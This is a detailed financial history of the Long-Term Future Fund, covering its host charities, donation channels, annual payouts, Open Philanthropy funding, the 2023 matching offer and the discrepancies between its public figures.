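# The finances of the Long-Term Future Fund: donors, payouts and reserves, 2017 to 2026

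## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and how did money pass through it?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF, or the Fund) was a pooled donation fund that paid for work on reducing catastrophic risks, in its later years mostly risks from artificial intelligence. It specialised in small and early-stage projects and often gave to individuals. An organisation called EA Funds ran it, along with three sister funds for global health, animal welfare and the infrastructure of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The Fund opened in February 2017, and its managers announced its closure in August 2026. By EA Funds' count, it made more than 820 grants in that time, worth just under $35 million.

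The Long-Term Future Fund pooled money from many donors and let its managers decide how to spend it. Someone who gave $500 chose a cause and a set of managers, but had no say over which researcher got the money. This spared small donors from reading hundreds of grant applications, but it relied heavily on their trust in the managers. Nick Beckstead was the only manager at the start. By early 2019 a committee had taken over, and it chose grants through a mix of independent votes and discussion, according to EA Funds' report on that spring's round, *April 2019* (2019). A few months later, in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then hosted the Fund, announced that Matthew Fallshaw was leaving the committee and that Matt Wage, already a member, would chair it. When the last team stepped back in 2026, it closed the Fund rather than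 hand on the name. The managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they did this partly because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended.

### One donation, step by step

The Fund had no legal existence, so it could not receive donations itself. If a donor gave $1,000 in 2019, the money went to a host charity, which then owned it and held it for the Fund's purpose. Charity accountants call such money a restricted fund. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) defines this as money that a charity must use within restrictions set by the donor, or that the charity raised for a particular purpose. The host therefore could not spend the $1,000 on its own conferences, but it could charge the restricted fund for the cost of raising and administering the money.

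The $1,000 was then pooled with other donations until the managers had applications they wanted to support. They read the applications, voted, and sent a list of recommended grants to the host, which could reject them. The host's staff checked that each grant fell within the Fund's scope, looked for any large risk of harm, and made sure that a charity could legally pay for it. The charity's trustees also had to approve the grant before staff collected bank details and sent the money. Around the start of 2020, EA Funds' project lead estimated the staff cost of this process at roughly $750 per grant, dividing about $90,000 of staff costs by about 120 grants a year. The managers were unpaid in those years.

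The Fund's records therefore distinguish "recommended" grants, which the fund managers had approved, from "paid out" grants, which had also passed the host's checks and left its bank account. The checks somewhat influenced which grants the managers recommended. The Fund's outgoing lead wrote in 2026 that grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy took up a disproportionate share of the host's time, and that he had gradually adjusted what he would consider to what the host could handle.

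Money also arrived unevenly. In early 2019, the managers had taken applications for about a month when an unexpected gift of about $715,000 came in. They reopened applications for another two weeks and ended with 21 grantees and a reported payout total of $875,150. The gift equalled about 82% of that total (our calculation).

### The host charities

The Fund's hosts were, in order, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Effective Ventures, and CEA again. The first change was a renaming of the same charity. Registered charity 1149828 in England and Wales was called the Centre for Effective Altruism when the Fund opened, and its trustees still signed accounts under that name in March 2022. Its next accounts, which reached the regulator in October 2023, used the name Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). A sister charity in the United States, Centre for Effective Altruism USA, became Effective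 Ventures Foundation USA. Having a charity in each country let EA Funds offer tax relief to both British and American donors.

The name "CEA" is confusing because it meant both the charity and a team inside it that runs conferences and supports local groups. EA Funds was part of that team until the end of 2020. Forum users MaxDalton and Jonas_ (2020) announced the separation that December in *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA*. Only the management separated. EA Funds stayed within the same legal charity, which continued to hold the money.

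In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures decided to turn all its projects into independent bodies and eventually wind the charity down. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) announced that EA Funds and the CEA team would leave together as one organisation called CEA, with a target date of 1 July 2025. Effective Ventures' accounts give the same date for the merger. The legal transfer of the money is harder to date, because the accounts list completion dates for other departing projects, such as 31 March 2025 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, but not for CEA or EA Funds. On 30 June 2025 the British charity still held £3.96 million for the grantmaking of all four funds. The change of management can reasonably be dated to July 2025, but the change of legal owner probably came somewhat later. By August 2026 the Fund's managers were describing CEA as the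 body that bore the legal risk of their grants.

### How donors gave

At first, the public gave through EA Funds' own website, where donors could choose any of the four funds or individual charities from a list. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* (2021), the trustees expected to transfer this donation platform to Giving What We Can (GWWC), a charity that promotes giving pledges, during the following year. GWWC's site then became the place where most members of the public encountered the Fund. In later years, EA Funds recommended GWWC to donors in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and every.org, an American donation site, to donors elsewhere. After the change of host, the every.org page of *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc* directed CEA's supporters to a separate page for the new organisation.

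Large donors could give without using the websites. EA Funds staff said they accepted more unusual arrangements from larger donors, and that the public donation figures did not include institutional money, such as grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy. EA Funds no longer accepts donations or applications for the Fund, according to its notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

### Why the public figures disagree

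EA Funds published a web dashboard with charts of donations and payouts. It labelled the donation chart as including gifts to its four principal funds, which a reader could easily take to mean all gifts. In December 2019 a donor noticed that the chart could not include all gifts, because the infrastructure fund, then called the Meta Fund, had paid out more than $2 million since it opened, while the dashboard showed less than $1.7 million coming in. The other funds seemed to have similar but smaller gaps.

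EA Funds' project lead replied that the numbers came from two systems. The donation total counted gifts that people registered through the platform, and the fund balances came from the charity's accounting software. If a large donor arranged a gift by some other route, it raised the balance and later the payouts but was not counted in the donation total. He said that reconciling the two systems would have been a lot of work and had not been a priority.

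The problem continued after the move to GWWC. When asked again some years later, staff said that the dashboard covered all individual giving through GWWC but left out institutional money. It also missed gifts made through every.org or by private arrangement, which tended to be the largest individual gifts. No public dashboard showed all donations. A decline in the donation chart could therefore mean that donors were leaving or that they were giving through a different channel.

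The figures also disagree because of timing. About 35% of a year's donations to EA Funds arrived in December, but the early dashboard compared years only up to the current date, so for most of the year its comparisons left December out. Published balances fell when staff entered a grant in the accounting system, usually at the time of payment, rather than when the managers recommended it, so a balance could include money the managers had already promised. The balances shown in December 2019 reflected only about half of the payments that the animal welfare and infrastructure funds had recommended in November.

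Payout reports, the public accounts of each round of grants, counted some money before it had been transferred. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists 13 grantees and a total of $415,697, and the managers added that "most" of the money had already reached the recipients. The timing error is weeks or months and should even out over a year or two. The dashboard's payout chart carries a warning that its data for 2024 may be incomplete.

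### What the charities' accounts contain

The British charity's audited accounts must record every gift, whatever route it took, but they last gave the Fund its own line in the year to June 2020. The charity began that year with £157,184 for the Fund. The next year it moved the Fund's remaining £261,046 into a single line for all of EA Funds' grantmaking, so the accounts no longer show the Fund's share.

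| Year to 30 June | What the line covers | Income | Spending | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The Fund alone, British charity | £516,214 | £412,352 | £261,046 |
| 2021 | All EA Funds grantmaking, British charity | £11,560,566 | £7,434,960 | £8,005,580 |
| 2022 | All EA Funds grantmaking, British and American charities | £51,188,260 | £39,668,048 | £19,525,789 |
| 2024 | All EA Funds grantmaking, British charity | £4,271,251 | £4,617,879 | £4,873,609 |
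| 2025 | All EA Funds grantmaking, British charity | £1,668,659 | £2,579,974 | £3,962,294 |

The closing balances for 2021 and 2024 also include transfers from other lines, of £3,879,974 and £251,889.

The columns are not a history of the Fund, or even of the four funds, because the combined line covers different things in different years. In 2021 it covered grants to every charity listed on the EA Funds website, so a gift for malaria nets counts in it. The figures for 2022, from Effective Ventures (2022), add the American charity, which the British one controlled from July 2021 to December 2022. The opening balance for that year is the British charity's alone, so some of the £51 million of income may be money that the American charity already had when the two sets of books were combined. By the end of June 2023 the line had fallen from £19.5 million to £4,968,348. The American money had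 left the books by then, and the accounts don't show how much of the fall was spending.

Gifts made through GWWC are also hard to trace. The accounts for 2024 and 2025 have a separate line for money that arrived through GWWC's platform, which held £6.28 million in June 2024 and £64,681 a year later. During that year the charity granted £4.9 million to a separate GWWC charity. The description of the line mentions partner charities and organisations that GWWC recommended. It is unclear whether a GWWC donor's gift to the Fund passed through this line, or how long it stayed there.

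There are smaller differences of definition. Donation income in the accounts includes the tax that the charity could reclaim on gifts, but Effective Ventures recorded some central charges to its projects as reductions of their income, so the income column for 2025 can understate what donors gave. The charity counted a grant as spending once it had given the recipient a valid expectation of getting the money, which could be before payment. The cost of running EA Funds had a separate line, which was £141,442 in deficit in June 2025, and CEA was to cover that deficit.

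American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, but it gives no separate amount for the Fund. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers calendar 2019, lists the Fund by name but reports the four funds as one programme with expenses of $4,526,428, of which $4,434,389 was grants. Centre for Effective Altruism's *2022 Form 990* (2023) also treats them as one programme. Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* puts grants through the four funds in 2019 at $9.8 million, plus $3.8 million passed on to individual charities. The American return would then account for about 45% of the four funds' grants (our own arithmetic, assuming that the two documents define grants in the same way). Most of the rest presumably went through the British charity, but its accounts run from July to June, so the two sets of figures can't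 simply be added. Adding them would also count some money twice, because the charities paid each other. In the year to June 2025, for example, the British charity sent £1.75 million to the American one and received £1.07 million from it.

As records of the whole charity, these documents are considerably more trustworthy than the dashboard. Crowe U.K. audited the 2025 accounts and found that they gave a true and fair view. It considered the recording of grant income one of the two areas most at risk of serious error or fraud, and designed its tests accordingly. The British charity filed its 2022 annual return 159 days late and the next two on time, according to the *Accounts and annual returns* page of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The Commission also opened an inquiry into the charity in 2023, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. It found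 that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's funds, as Effective Ventures reported in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry*.

The auditor's opinion covers the charity as a whole, and there is no audited figure for the Fund after June 2020. The accounts are best used as an upper limit and a rough check on the combined money of the four funds. The payout reports are a better source for the Fund's grants, although their timing is imprecise. The Fund's income is the weakest part of the record, because neither the accounts nor the dashboard gives a complete figure for any year.

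## How much did the Fund pay out each year?

Payouts grew from about $1 million in 2018 to roughly $9 million in 2022, the Fund's largest year. They then fell to about $5.5 million in 2024, and probably to about half that annual amount by the end of the period. Reported payouts through March 2024 total about $26.4 million. No report covers the following 29 months, so the last row of the table is an estimate, made by subtracting the reported payouts from the lifetime total of just under $35 million.

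| Period | Rounds or reports | Total paid out | Grants | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One grant | about $14,000 | 1 | about $1,300 |
| 2018 | $917,002 and $95,500 | $1,012,502 | 9 | $84,000 |
| 2019 | $875,150, $415,697 and $466,000 | about $1,757,000 | 34 in the first two rounds | $146,000 |
| 2020 | Whole year | about $1,400,000 | – | $117,000 |
| Late 2020 to December 2021 | $1,650,795, $982,469 and $2,081,577 | $4,714,841 | 34 in the last report | $393,000 |
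| January 2022 to April 2023 | One report | $12,160,000 | 327 | $760,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | One report | $5,363,105 | 141 | $488,000 |
| April 2024 to August 2026 | None (derived) | about $8,600,000 | – | about $300,000 |

We calculated the combined totals, the averages and everything in the last row. We counted the 2017 average from February, when the Fund opened, and assumed a 12-month period for the late 2020 to 2021 average.

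### Periods, overlaps and three different totals

The later reports don't follow calendar years. Dividing each report's total evenly among the months it covers gives about $9.1 million for 2022 and $6.9 million for 2023. The managers also counted about $9.1 million, across 263 grants, from March 2022 to March 2023, so the even split can't be far wrong. It probably puts slightly too much in 2022, because spending had reached about $1 million a month by the spring of 2023.

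A few grants from late 2020 may also be counted twice, because the $1.4 million covers the whole calendar year and the report that gives $1,650,795 starts in late 2020. If so, the $26.4 million is a little too high and the estimate for the last years is a little too low.

Running totals drawn from the reports were often out of date. EA Forum's *Long-Term Future Fund*, an encyclopedia entry about the Fund, puts payouts at over $8.9 million "as of August 2022". The table's rows up to December 2021 also add up to $8.9 million, so the entry's figure is probably a sum of the published reports, which left out roughly $6 million in payouts from the first eight months of 2022.

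The difference between recommended and paid-out grants matters more. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $13.0 million in recommended grants and $12.16 million in paid-out grants. The header of the same page gives $12.6 million without explaining what it counts. The table uses the paid figure. Some of the gap was due to timing. For example, the managers had approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year researching AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but the Fund had not yet paid him when they wrote the report.

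Other approved grants were never paid. Grantees withdrew three of them, worth $102,000, during the period covered by *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues). The gap between recommended and paid amounts was larger in the last report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which lists $6,290,550 recommended and $5,363,105 paid out. About 15% of the recommended money had not been paid out, compared with about 6% in the previous report. Using the recommended figures for both reports would make the total about $1.8 million higher.

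The individual grants that the Fund published add up to less than it paid out, because some grantees asked the managers not to publish a report on their grants. In the sixteen months to April 2023, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million made this request, as did another 13 who received $529,819 in the following eleven months.

Refunds are a much smaller problem. In the year to June 2024, according to Effective Ventures, the company Conjecture returned £12,129 it had not spent on a workshop. This was probably part of the $72,827 the Fund had granted Conjecture for a two-day workshop with Japanese AI researchers. The University of Cambridge returned £41,349 in the same year because Effective Ventures had mistakenly paid a grant in pounds instead of dollars. The accounts don't show which of the charity's projects made that grant.

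### From four large grants to hundreds of small ones

Four grants made up 91% of the money paid out in 2018. Nick Beckstead, who was still the only manager, paid them on 15 August, from donations that had been building up since the Fund opened. Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, lists them as follows:

- $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment
- $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning
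- $162,537 to CEA, for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities
- $91,450 to 80,000 Hours.

MIRI received 53% of that payout. Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's number of staff, then gave MIRI somewhat more because donors had shown more interest in the Fund than in the infrastructure fund, which he also managed. He thought these organisations were much less short of money than they used to be. He suggested that they spend the grants on saving staff time, for example through better electronics or help with childcare, but left the choice to them. He did not consider university researchers, because university rules would have made that kind of spending difficult.

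The four grants marked "LTF" in this report came from the Fund and add up to $917,002. The page lists seven grants worth $1,442,820 because Beckstead wrote up the grants from both of his funds together. The copy filed under the infrastructure fund has $526,000 in its header, which is that fund's share.

The November round was about a tenth of the size, at about $95,500. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants, although its header shows four grantees. The grants went to a summer school on AI safety ($21,000), an online forecasting community ($20,000), an informal one-day conference on alignment (about $4,500), MIRI again ($40,000) and Ought, a nonprofit that was trying out alignment ideas in real applications ($10,000). The conference money depended on the organisers deciding to go ahead, so the Fund may have paid out slightly less.

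Most later grants were much smaller than Beckstead's four, which averaged $229,000. The average grant was about $42,000 in the first round of 2019, $61,000 in late 2021 and $37,000 in the sixteen months to April 2023 (our calculations). The Fund still made some large grants. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs promising alignment researchers with mentors, received $316,000 in June 2022, but that was less than 3% of what the Fund paid out in those sixteen months. One small grant gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computer chips for a set of experiments.

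The number of grants is also larger than the number of people or projects, because some received more than one. Logan Smith, who worked on tools for alignment research and later on interpreting language models, received $40,000 every six months for two years. Turner had received three grants before the one for $220,000.

### Why payouts rose and then fell

Bergal and colleagues report that the Fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The number of grants rose even faster, from six or seven a month in late 2021 to about 20 a month over the next sixteen months. Monthly payouts only roughly doubled, because the average grant shrank. The growth depended on more money from large donors as well as more applicants. It was not an obvious outcome in January 2022, when people were seriously discussing whether to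 shut the Fund and let another organisation take over its main functions.

After April 2023 the average grant stayed at about $38,000, but the number of grants fell to about 13 a month, so almost all of the fall in payouts came from making fewer grants. People were still applying, though. The managers counted 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, or 75 a month, which was below the early 2023 peak but above the average for 2022.

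The managers' acceptance rate changed. They published two versions of this rate, one of which leaves out "desk rejections" (applications they turned down without a full evaluation).

- **Late 2021:** 54% without desk rejections.
- **January 2022 to April 2023:** 50.0% without desk rejections and 37.4% with them.
- **May 2023 to March 2024:** 23.7% without desk rejections (159 of 672) and 19.3% with them (159 of 825).

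If the managers had kept accepting 37.4% of all applications, they would have recommended about $12 million in those eleven months instead of $6.3 million (our calculation, using the average size of the grants they did recommend). They didn't have that much, and they had raised their standard for funding as money ran short.

A shortage of money was probably the main cause of the fall, but the managers had also changed what they wanted to fund. Zhang and colleagues write that the Fund applied a stricter standard to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because other funders and employers had become more interested in it. The fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch (2024), wrote in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that over the previous year or two the Fund had moved away from grants to people just starting their careers. Courses and mentoring programmes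 had begun to serve them instead. The published figures don't show how much these choices contributed to the fall.

The acceptance rates for 2022 and early 2023 also need some caution. The monthly averages imply about 1,190 applications over those sixteen months, and the 327 paid grants are only 28% of that. Even counting approved grants that had not been paid, the share is well below the published 37.4%, so the published rate must leave out a fair number of applications, perhaps those that applicants had withdrawn or managers had not yet decided. Paid grants as a share of all applications still fell sharply, from 28% to 17%.

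### Estimating the last 29 months

The managers stopped writing payout reports after March 2024. The forum post *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains that the reports took time managers could have spent evaluating grants, and came out later than its author would have liked. EA Funds hoped a database would stay more up to date. Around the end of 2024, Zhang told donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund that there was still no report more recent than March, but he hoped to change that soon.

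The Fund paid out $5.5 million in 2024, according to *How many USD will the Long Term Future Fund (LTFF) pay out*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. (The Fund had given Manifold's founders $200,000 to build the site.) The question's creator took the figure from the Fund's website and settled the question in February 2025, once the data for 2024 seemed complete. The 2024 figure makes it possible to split up the $8.6 million left for April 2024 to August 2026.

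The last payout report already covers the first three months of 2024. At that report's average rate, the Fund paid out about $1.5 million in those months, which leaves $4.0 million for April to December, or $0.45 million a month. About $4.5 million then remains for the twenty months from January 2025 to August 2026, or $0.23 million a month. If payouts in early 2024 were half or double the assumed $1.5 million, the monthly rate for 2025 and 2026 would be about $0.19 million or $0.30 million. Payouts therefore seem to have held up fairly well through 2024, with most of the later fall coming in 2025 and 2026.

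This estimate is still rough, partly because it is unclear whether the lifetime total of $35 million counts recommended or paid-out grants. EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers 1,591 grants from all four funds between 2017 and 2025, lists grants that EA Funds recommended. If the lifetime total comes from the same records, it should be compared with the recommended figures in the last two reports, which would leave about $6.8 million of recommended grants over the 29 months. Counting the Fund's entries in the database would give better dates than this subtraction does, but it would also cover recommended grants and would probably miss those that grantees asked to keep private.

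Other evidence also points to a slowdown in 2025. The British charity Effective Ventures granted £1.68 million to 241 individuals in the year to June 2024, and £0.76 million to 224 individuals in the following year. These figures are only weak evidence about the Fund, because they cover all the charity's projects and exclude its American sister charity, but individuals were a large part of what the Fund supported. EA Funds also stopped making grants from 1 June to 31 July 2025, around the time it merged with CEA. For a while, the Fund could not accept applications for grants running beyond the end of August 2025.

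The managers also had less reason to keep up the pace. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing lead wrote that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical AI safety, career changes and policy, and that he and his colleagues had other work that felt more valuable than evaluating grants. Most of them had always evaluated grants part-time. He thought processing many small grants within CEA needed dedicated staff.

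### How much did the managers think they could use?

The managers gave a figure four times for how much money the Fund could use or needed. The first time was in the November 2018 round, when they had received more than 50 applications from smaller projects and would have liked to give them a total of about $250,000. They expected similar applications every three months, which they thought would take about $800,000 a year. They thought a sensible split was 40% for small projects and 60% for established organisations, which brings the annual total to $2 million. The Fund paid out about $1.76 million in 2019, close to the higher figure.

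In 2021 the managers' range for annual payouts was $3 million to $8 million. The reports covering that year list about $4.7 million in payouts, including some from late 2020. In 2022 the Fund paid out more than $8 million.

In mid-2023 the Fund's managers wanted at least $10 million for the coming year. Bergal and colleagues put average spending at about $1 million a month in March, April and May, a rate at which $10 million would have lasted about ten months. From May 2023 to March 2024, the Fund paid out money at a yearly rate of about $5.9 million, a little under 60% of the $10 million target.

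In late 2024, Linch argued that the Fund needed "well over $1M annually" to do its job at all. He reasoned that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work at a typical stipend of $100,000. Split evenly, it would support perhaps five to ten people in training and two to five established researchers outside the AI companies. He called this a minimum viable scale, arguably too small for the Fund's broader goals. The Fund was paying out about $5.5 million that year. The estimated $2.7 million a year for 2025 and 2026 is still above his minimum, but only about a quarter of what the managers had asked for in 2023.

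## Who supplied the money?

The Fund's money came from individuals, other grantmakers and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was its largest known donor. In August 2023 EA Funds stated that most of the Fund's money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, but gave no breakdown. The public figures cover single gifts, single years, or money that the Fund shared with the infrastructure fund, and they don't add up to the Fund's income.

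### Individual donors

The best figure for ordinary giving comes from mid-2023, when Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, estimated from the previous few months that the public would give the Fund about $120,000 a month, or $720,000 over half a year. The managers thought they could usefully spend $1 million a month, so these gifts would have covered about 12% of that.

Giving had declined over the previous year. Parikh blamed this partly on falling prices for cryptocurrency and technology shares, which suggests that a fair number of donors held them. Linch (2023), in a joint fundraising appeal with Parikh, also blamed the collapse of FTX, which had left other organisations short of money too. EA Funds had also put little work into finding donors. In a comment under the August announcement, it estimated that it spent something like 100 times as much time evaluating grants as raising money.

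An unexpected gift of about $715,000 in early 2019, which the managers reported on the EA Forum, equaled about six months of public giving at the 2023 rate. Some donors gave cryptocurrency in 2018. Effective Ventures now sells such gifts as soon as it receives them, so that later price changes don't affect the charity, but it is unclear whether the fund's host did this in 2018.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

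In early 2021 the managers expected to spend far more than the year before but did not have the money. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), they applied for $1 million to $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking process that mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 through SFF that year, 45% to 68% of the request.

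The managers also referred two grants, worth $120,000 in total, to private funders in that round. Such money wouldn't appear in the Fund's income or payouts if the funders paid the grantees directly.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation

From 2023, people could also support the Fund indirectly, through GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund. This was for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks but preferred to let GWWC's researchers choose the grantmaker. GWWC planned to give half of the money to the Long-Term Future Fund and half to a similar fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

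It reached this decision after evaluating six charity evaluators and grantmakers, two in each of three cause areas. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes the method. The researchers started with general questions and asked each organisation for information. They then chose the questions whose answers would change their decision, asked the organisation to comment on them, and investigated until they thought they could justify a verdict. They spent about ten researcher-days per organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence.

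GWWC gave the Fund its "top-rated" label. It thought the Fund had high-quality applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them, and could use more money. It also wanted the managers to record their reasoning better and answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to the Fund's difficulty adding grantmaking capacity as applications rose.

The label was weaker than it sounds, because GWWC had evaluated only two funds in this area. It found no clear reason to prefer the Fund to Longview's or the reverse, and it knew of no clearly better option. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that GWWC first asked whether an evaluator "reliably" supported the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard if it was taken literally. GWWC had actually meant that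 it had evaluated nothing clearly better.

Townsend also acknowledges that the researchers had no deep expertise in catastrophic risk and that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. He lists a conflict of interest as well, because GWWC and Longview's fund belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. EA Funds belonged to it too, so the same conflict applied to GWWC's verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund.

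### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy published each of its grants to EA Funds individually. The table gives the amounts it recommended, which may differ from what EA Funds received in a given year.

| Date | Recommended amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 over two years | Grants by the Fund and the infrastructure fund |
| After February 2022 | $4,929,000 | Grants by the infrastructure fund only |
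| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | Grants by both funds, and operating costs |
| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Grants by both funds, and operating costs |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | Grants by both funds, and operating costs |
| 2025 | $602,000 | EA Funds' operating costs |
| Not stated | $573,000 | EA Funds' operating costs |

The first row comes from Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022). Good Ventures is the foundation that funded most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy describes the $3,150,000 as two grants but gives no date. The date in the table comes from the next announcement, Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* (2023), which mentions earlier support in February. Open Philanthropy meant the $4,929,000 only for the infrastructure fund, so it does not belong in the Long-Term Future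 Fund's total.

The four shared awards total about $19.3 million, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the split between the funds. Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share of the Fund's money in 2022 at about 45%, and Linch puts it at 40% (and at 84% for the infrastructure fund). If the Fund took in about as much as it paid out that year, which was roughly $9.1 million based on an even split of its payout report, Open Philanthropy supplied $3.6 million to $4.1 million. Half of the February 2022 award would be $3.9 million, so an even division between the two funds is at least plausible, although that award was meant to last two years.

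The December 2023 award appears to be payment of a matching offer Open Philanthropy made that August. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) and Open Philanthropy both give the total as $5,026,513 and do not mention the match. But by late December, Open Philanthropy owed the Fund $3.5 million and the infrastructure fund about $1.3 million under that offer. Paying those sums would leave about $230,000 of the award for operating costs and any later matched gifts.

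We estimate that Open Philanthropy gave the Fund about $10.7 million, equal to around 30% of the Fund's lifetime grants. This assumes that the Fund received half of the first three shared awards and $3.5 million of the fourth. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because part of the 2023 money paid for operations.

### Who paid the running costs?

In the year before August 2023, Open Philanthropy also covered EA Funds' whole operating budget, about $700,000 for the four funds. Linch wrote that the Fund and the infrastructure fund accounted for the vast majority of this. About 60% to 80% of the budget went to Effective Ventures' operations team, for legal work, technology and sending out grants. The rest paid for contractors, Parikh's salary of about $100,000, and grantmakers at $60 an hour, though many volunteered.

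Because Open Philanthropy paid these costs, all of the money from public donors could go to grants. Linch wanted the donors to pay the costs instead, which he thought would show them the true cost of grantmaking. He expected costs of about $800,000 a year and suggested that donors to each of the two funds pay $400,000, which would have left about 94% to 97% of their gifts for grantees. The change was still under discussion when he wrote.

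Open Philanthropy continued to fund at least some of the costs. It gave $602,000, mainly for the salaries of staff working on operations and grant logistics, about two years after the two organisations had set out to separate (Open Philanthropy, 2025). An undated Open Philanthropy announcement describes a grant of $573,000 for similar work.

### The separation of August 2023

By 2023 some people held senior roles at both EA Funds and Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal had chaired the Fund since February 2021 and had worked at Open Philanthropy since that April. Max Daniel chaired the infrastructure fund and had joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, EA Funds' host, and as a board member she regularly met Parikh to hear updates and give advice. Bergal and Daniel worked for the funds as volunteers.

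Open Philanthropy's staff were the first to propose the separation, in early 2023. Both they and Parikh had become more interested in having a clearly independent grantmaker after the FTX Future Fund, another large funder in the field, shut down. Daniel was to step down as a fund chair on 2 August and Bergal in October, and Parikh would report to a different board member. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let people who worked at Open Philanthropy chair a fund, but it did not rule them out as ordinary fund managers.

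Parikh's main argument was that small projects relied too heavily on one funder. He thought people might be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy if they could get money elsewhere, and that EA Funds could support work Open Philanthropy found less promising. He also wanted to reduce the risk that one organisation's actions would damage the other. Reliance on Open Philanthropy had already affected the Fund's own decisions, because some managers thought they should give its views more weight than either Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. He expected that the change would require EA Funds to spend a lot of time fundraising and would leave good applications unfunded.

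Zabel wanted the funds to depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them, but also to have time to find other supporters, so she replaced a fixed grant with matching. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. She warned donors not to read this as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy's money would otherwise probably have gone to its other grants aimed at improving the long-run future.

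The offer excluded donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, longtermist work and the reduction of existential risks. Zabel thought that matching their donations could make the funds more dependent on the field's existing major funders.

Matching also changed the effect of a small gift. Linch pointed out that under fixed grants, Open Philanthropy could respond to an extra $1 from the public by giving EA Funds $1 less and spending it elsewhere. The donor would then in effect be supporting Open Philanthropy's other projects. Under the match, an eligible gift brought more of Open Philanthropy's money to the Fund.

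### How large was the gap?

Parikh calculated the monthly shortfall. Donors were giving about $120,000 a month, and Open Philanthropy would add $240,000, for a total of $360,000. The managers wanted $1 million, which left a gap of $640,000. Because Open Philanthropy would add $2 for each extra dollar donated, donors could close the gap by giving another $213,000 a month, or about $1.27 million over six months.

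The calculation leaves out Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million cap on matching. Gifts of $333,000 a month would reach $2 million in six months and require $4 million in matching, but the cap meant that only the first $1.75 million in gifts was matched. With the cap included, the extra gifts needed rise to about $1.8 million (our calculation).

Linch's appeal took the cap into account and added $200,000 for running costs, which put the Fund's need at $6.2 million over six months. Open Philanthropy would supply $3.5 million, leaving $2.7 million for other donors. That was about $2 million more than they were expected to give.

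By 13 September the Fund had raised about $1.1 million, including some very credible promises. Matching brought this to $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Linch no longer considered the Fund very short of money for that period, though he thought it could still use more well. According to EA Funds (2023), donors had reached the cap by 21 December, about a month before the offer expired. The infrastructure fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million.

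The Fund's donors gave at least $1.75 million in less than five months, roughly three times the rate of $120,000 a month that Parikh had forecast. Some of this money would probably have come later anyway, since Linch suspected that regular donors had given early in response to the appeal.

The match did less to make the Fund financially independent. Open Philanthropy supplied two thirds of the gifts and matching money ($3.5 million of $5.25 million), compared with 40% to 45% of the Fund's money in 2022. It had given up some control over how much the Fund received, but it probably paid for a larger share of the grants in those months than before.

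### Did the Fund serve insiders?

In a comment on the August announcement, a self-described longtime donor wrote that the Fund and the infrastructure fund had seemed like a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures to hand out to friends. The commenter hoped the separation would change this, and later added that the impression might be outdated or unfair to the Long-Term Future Fund in particular.

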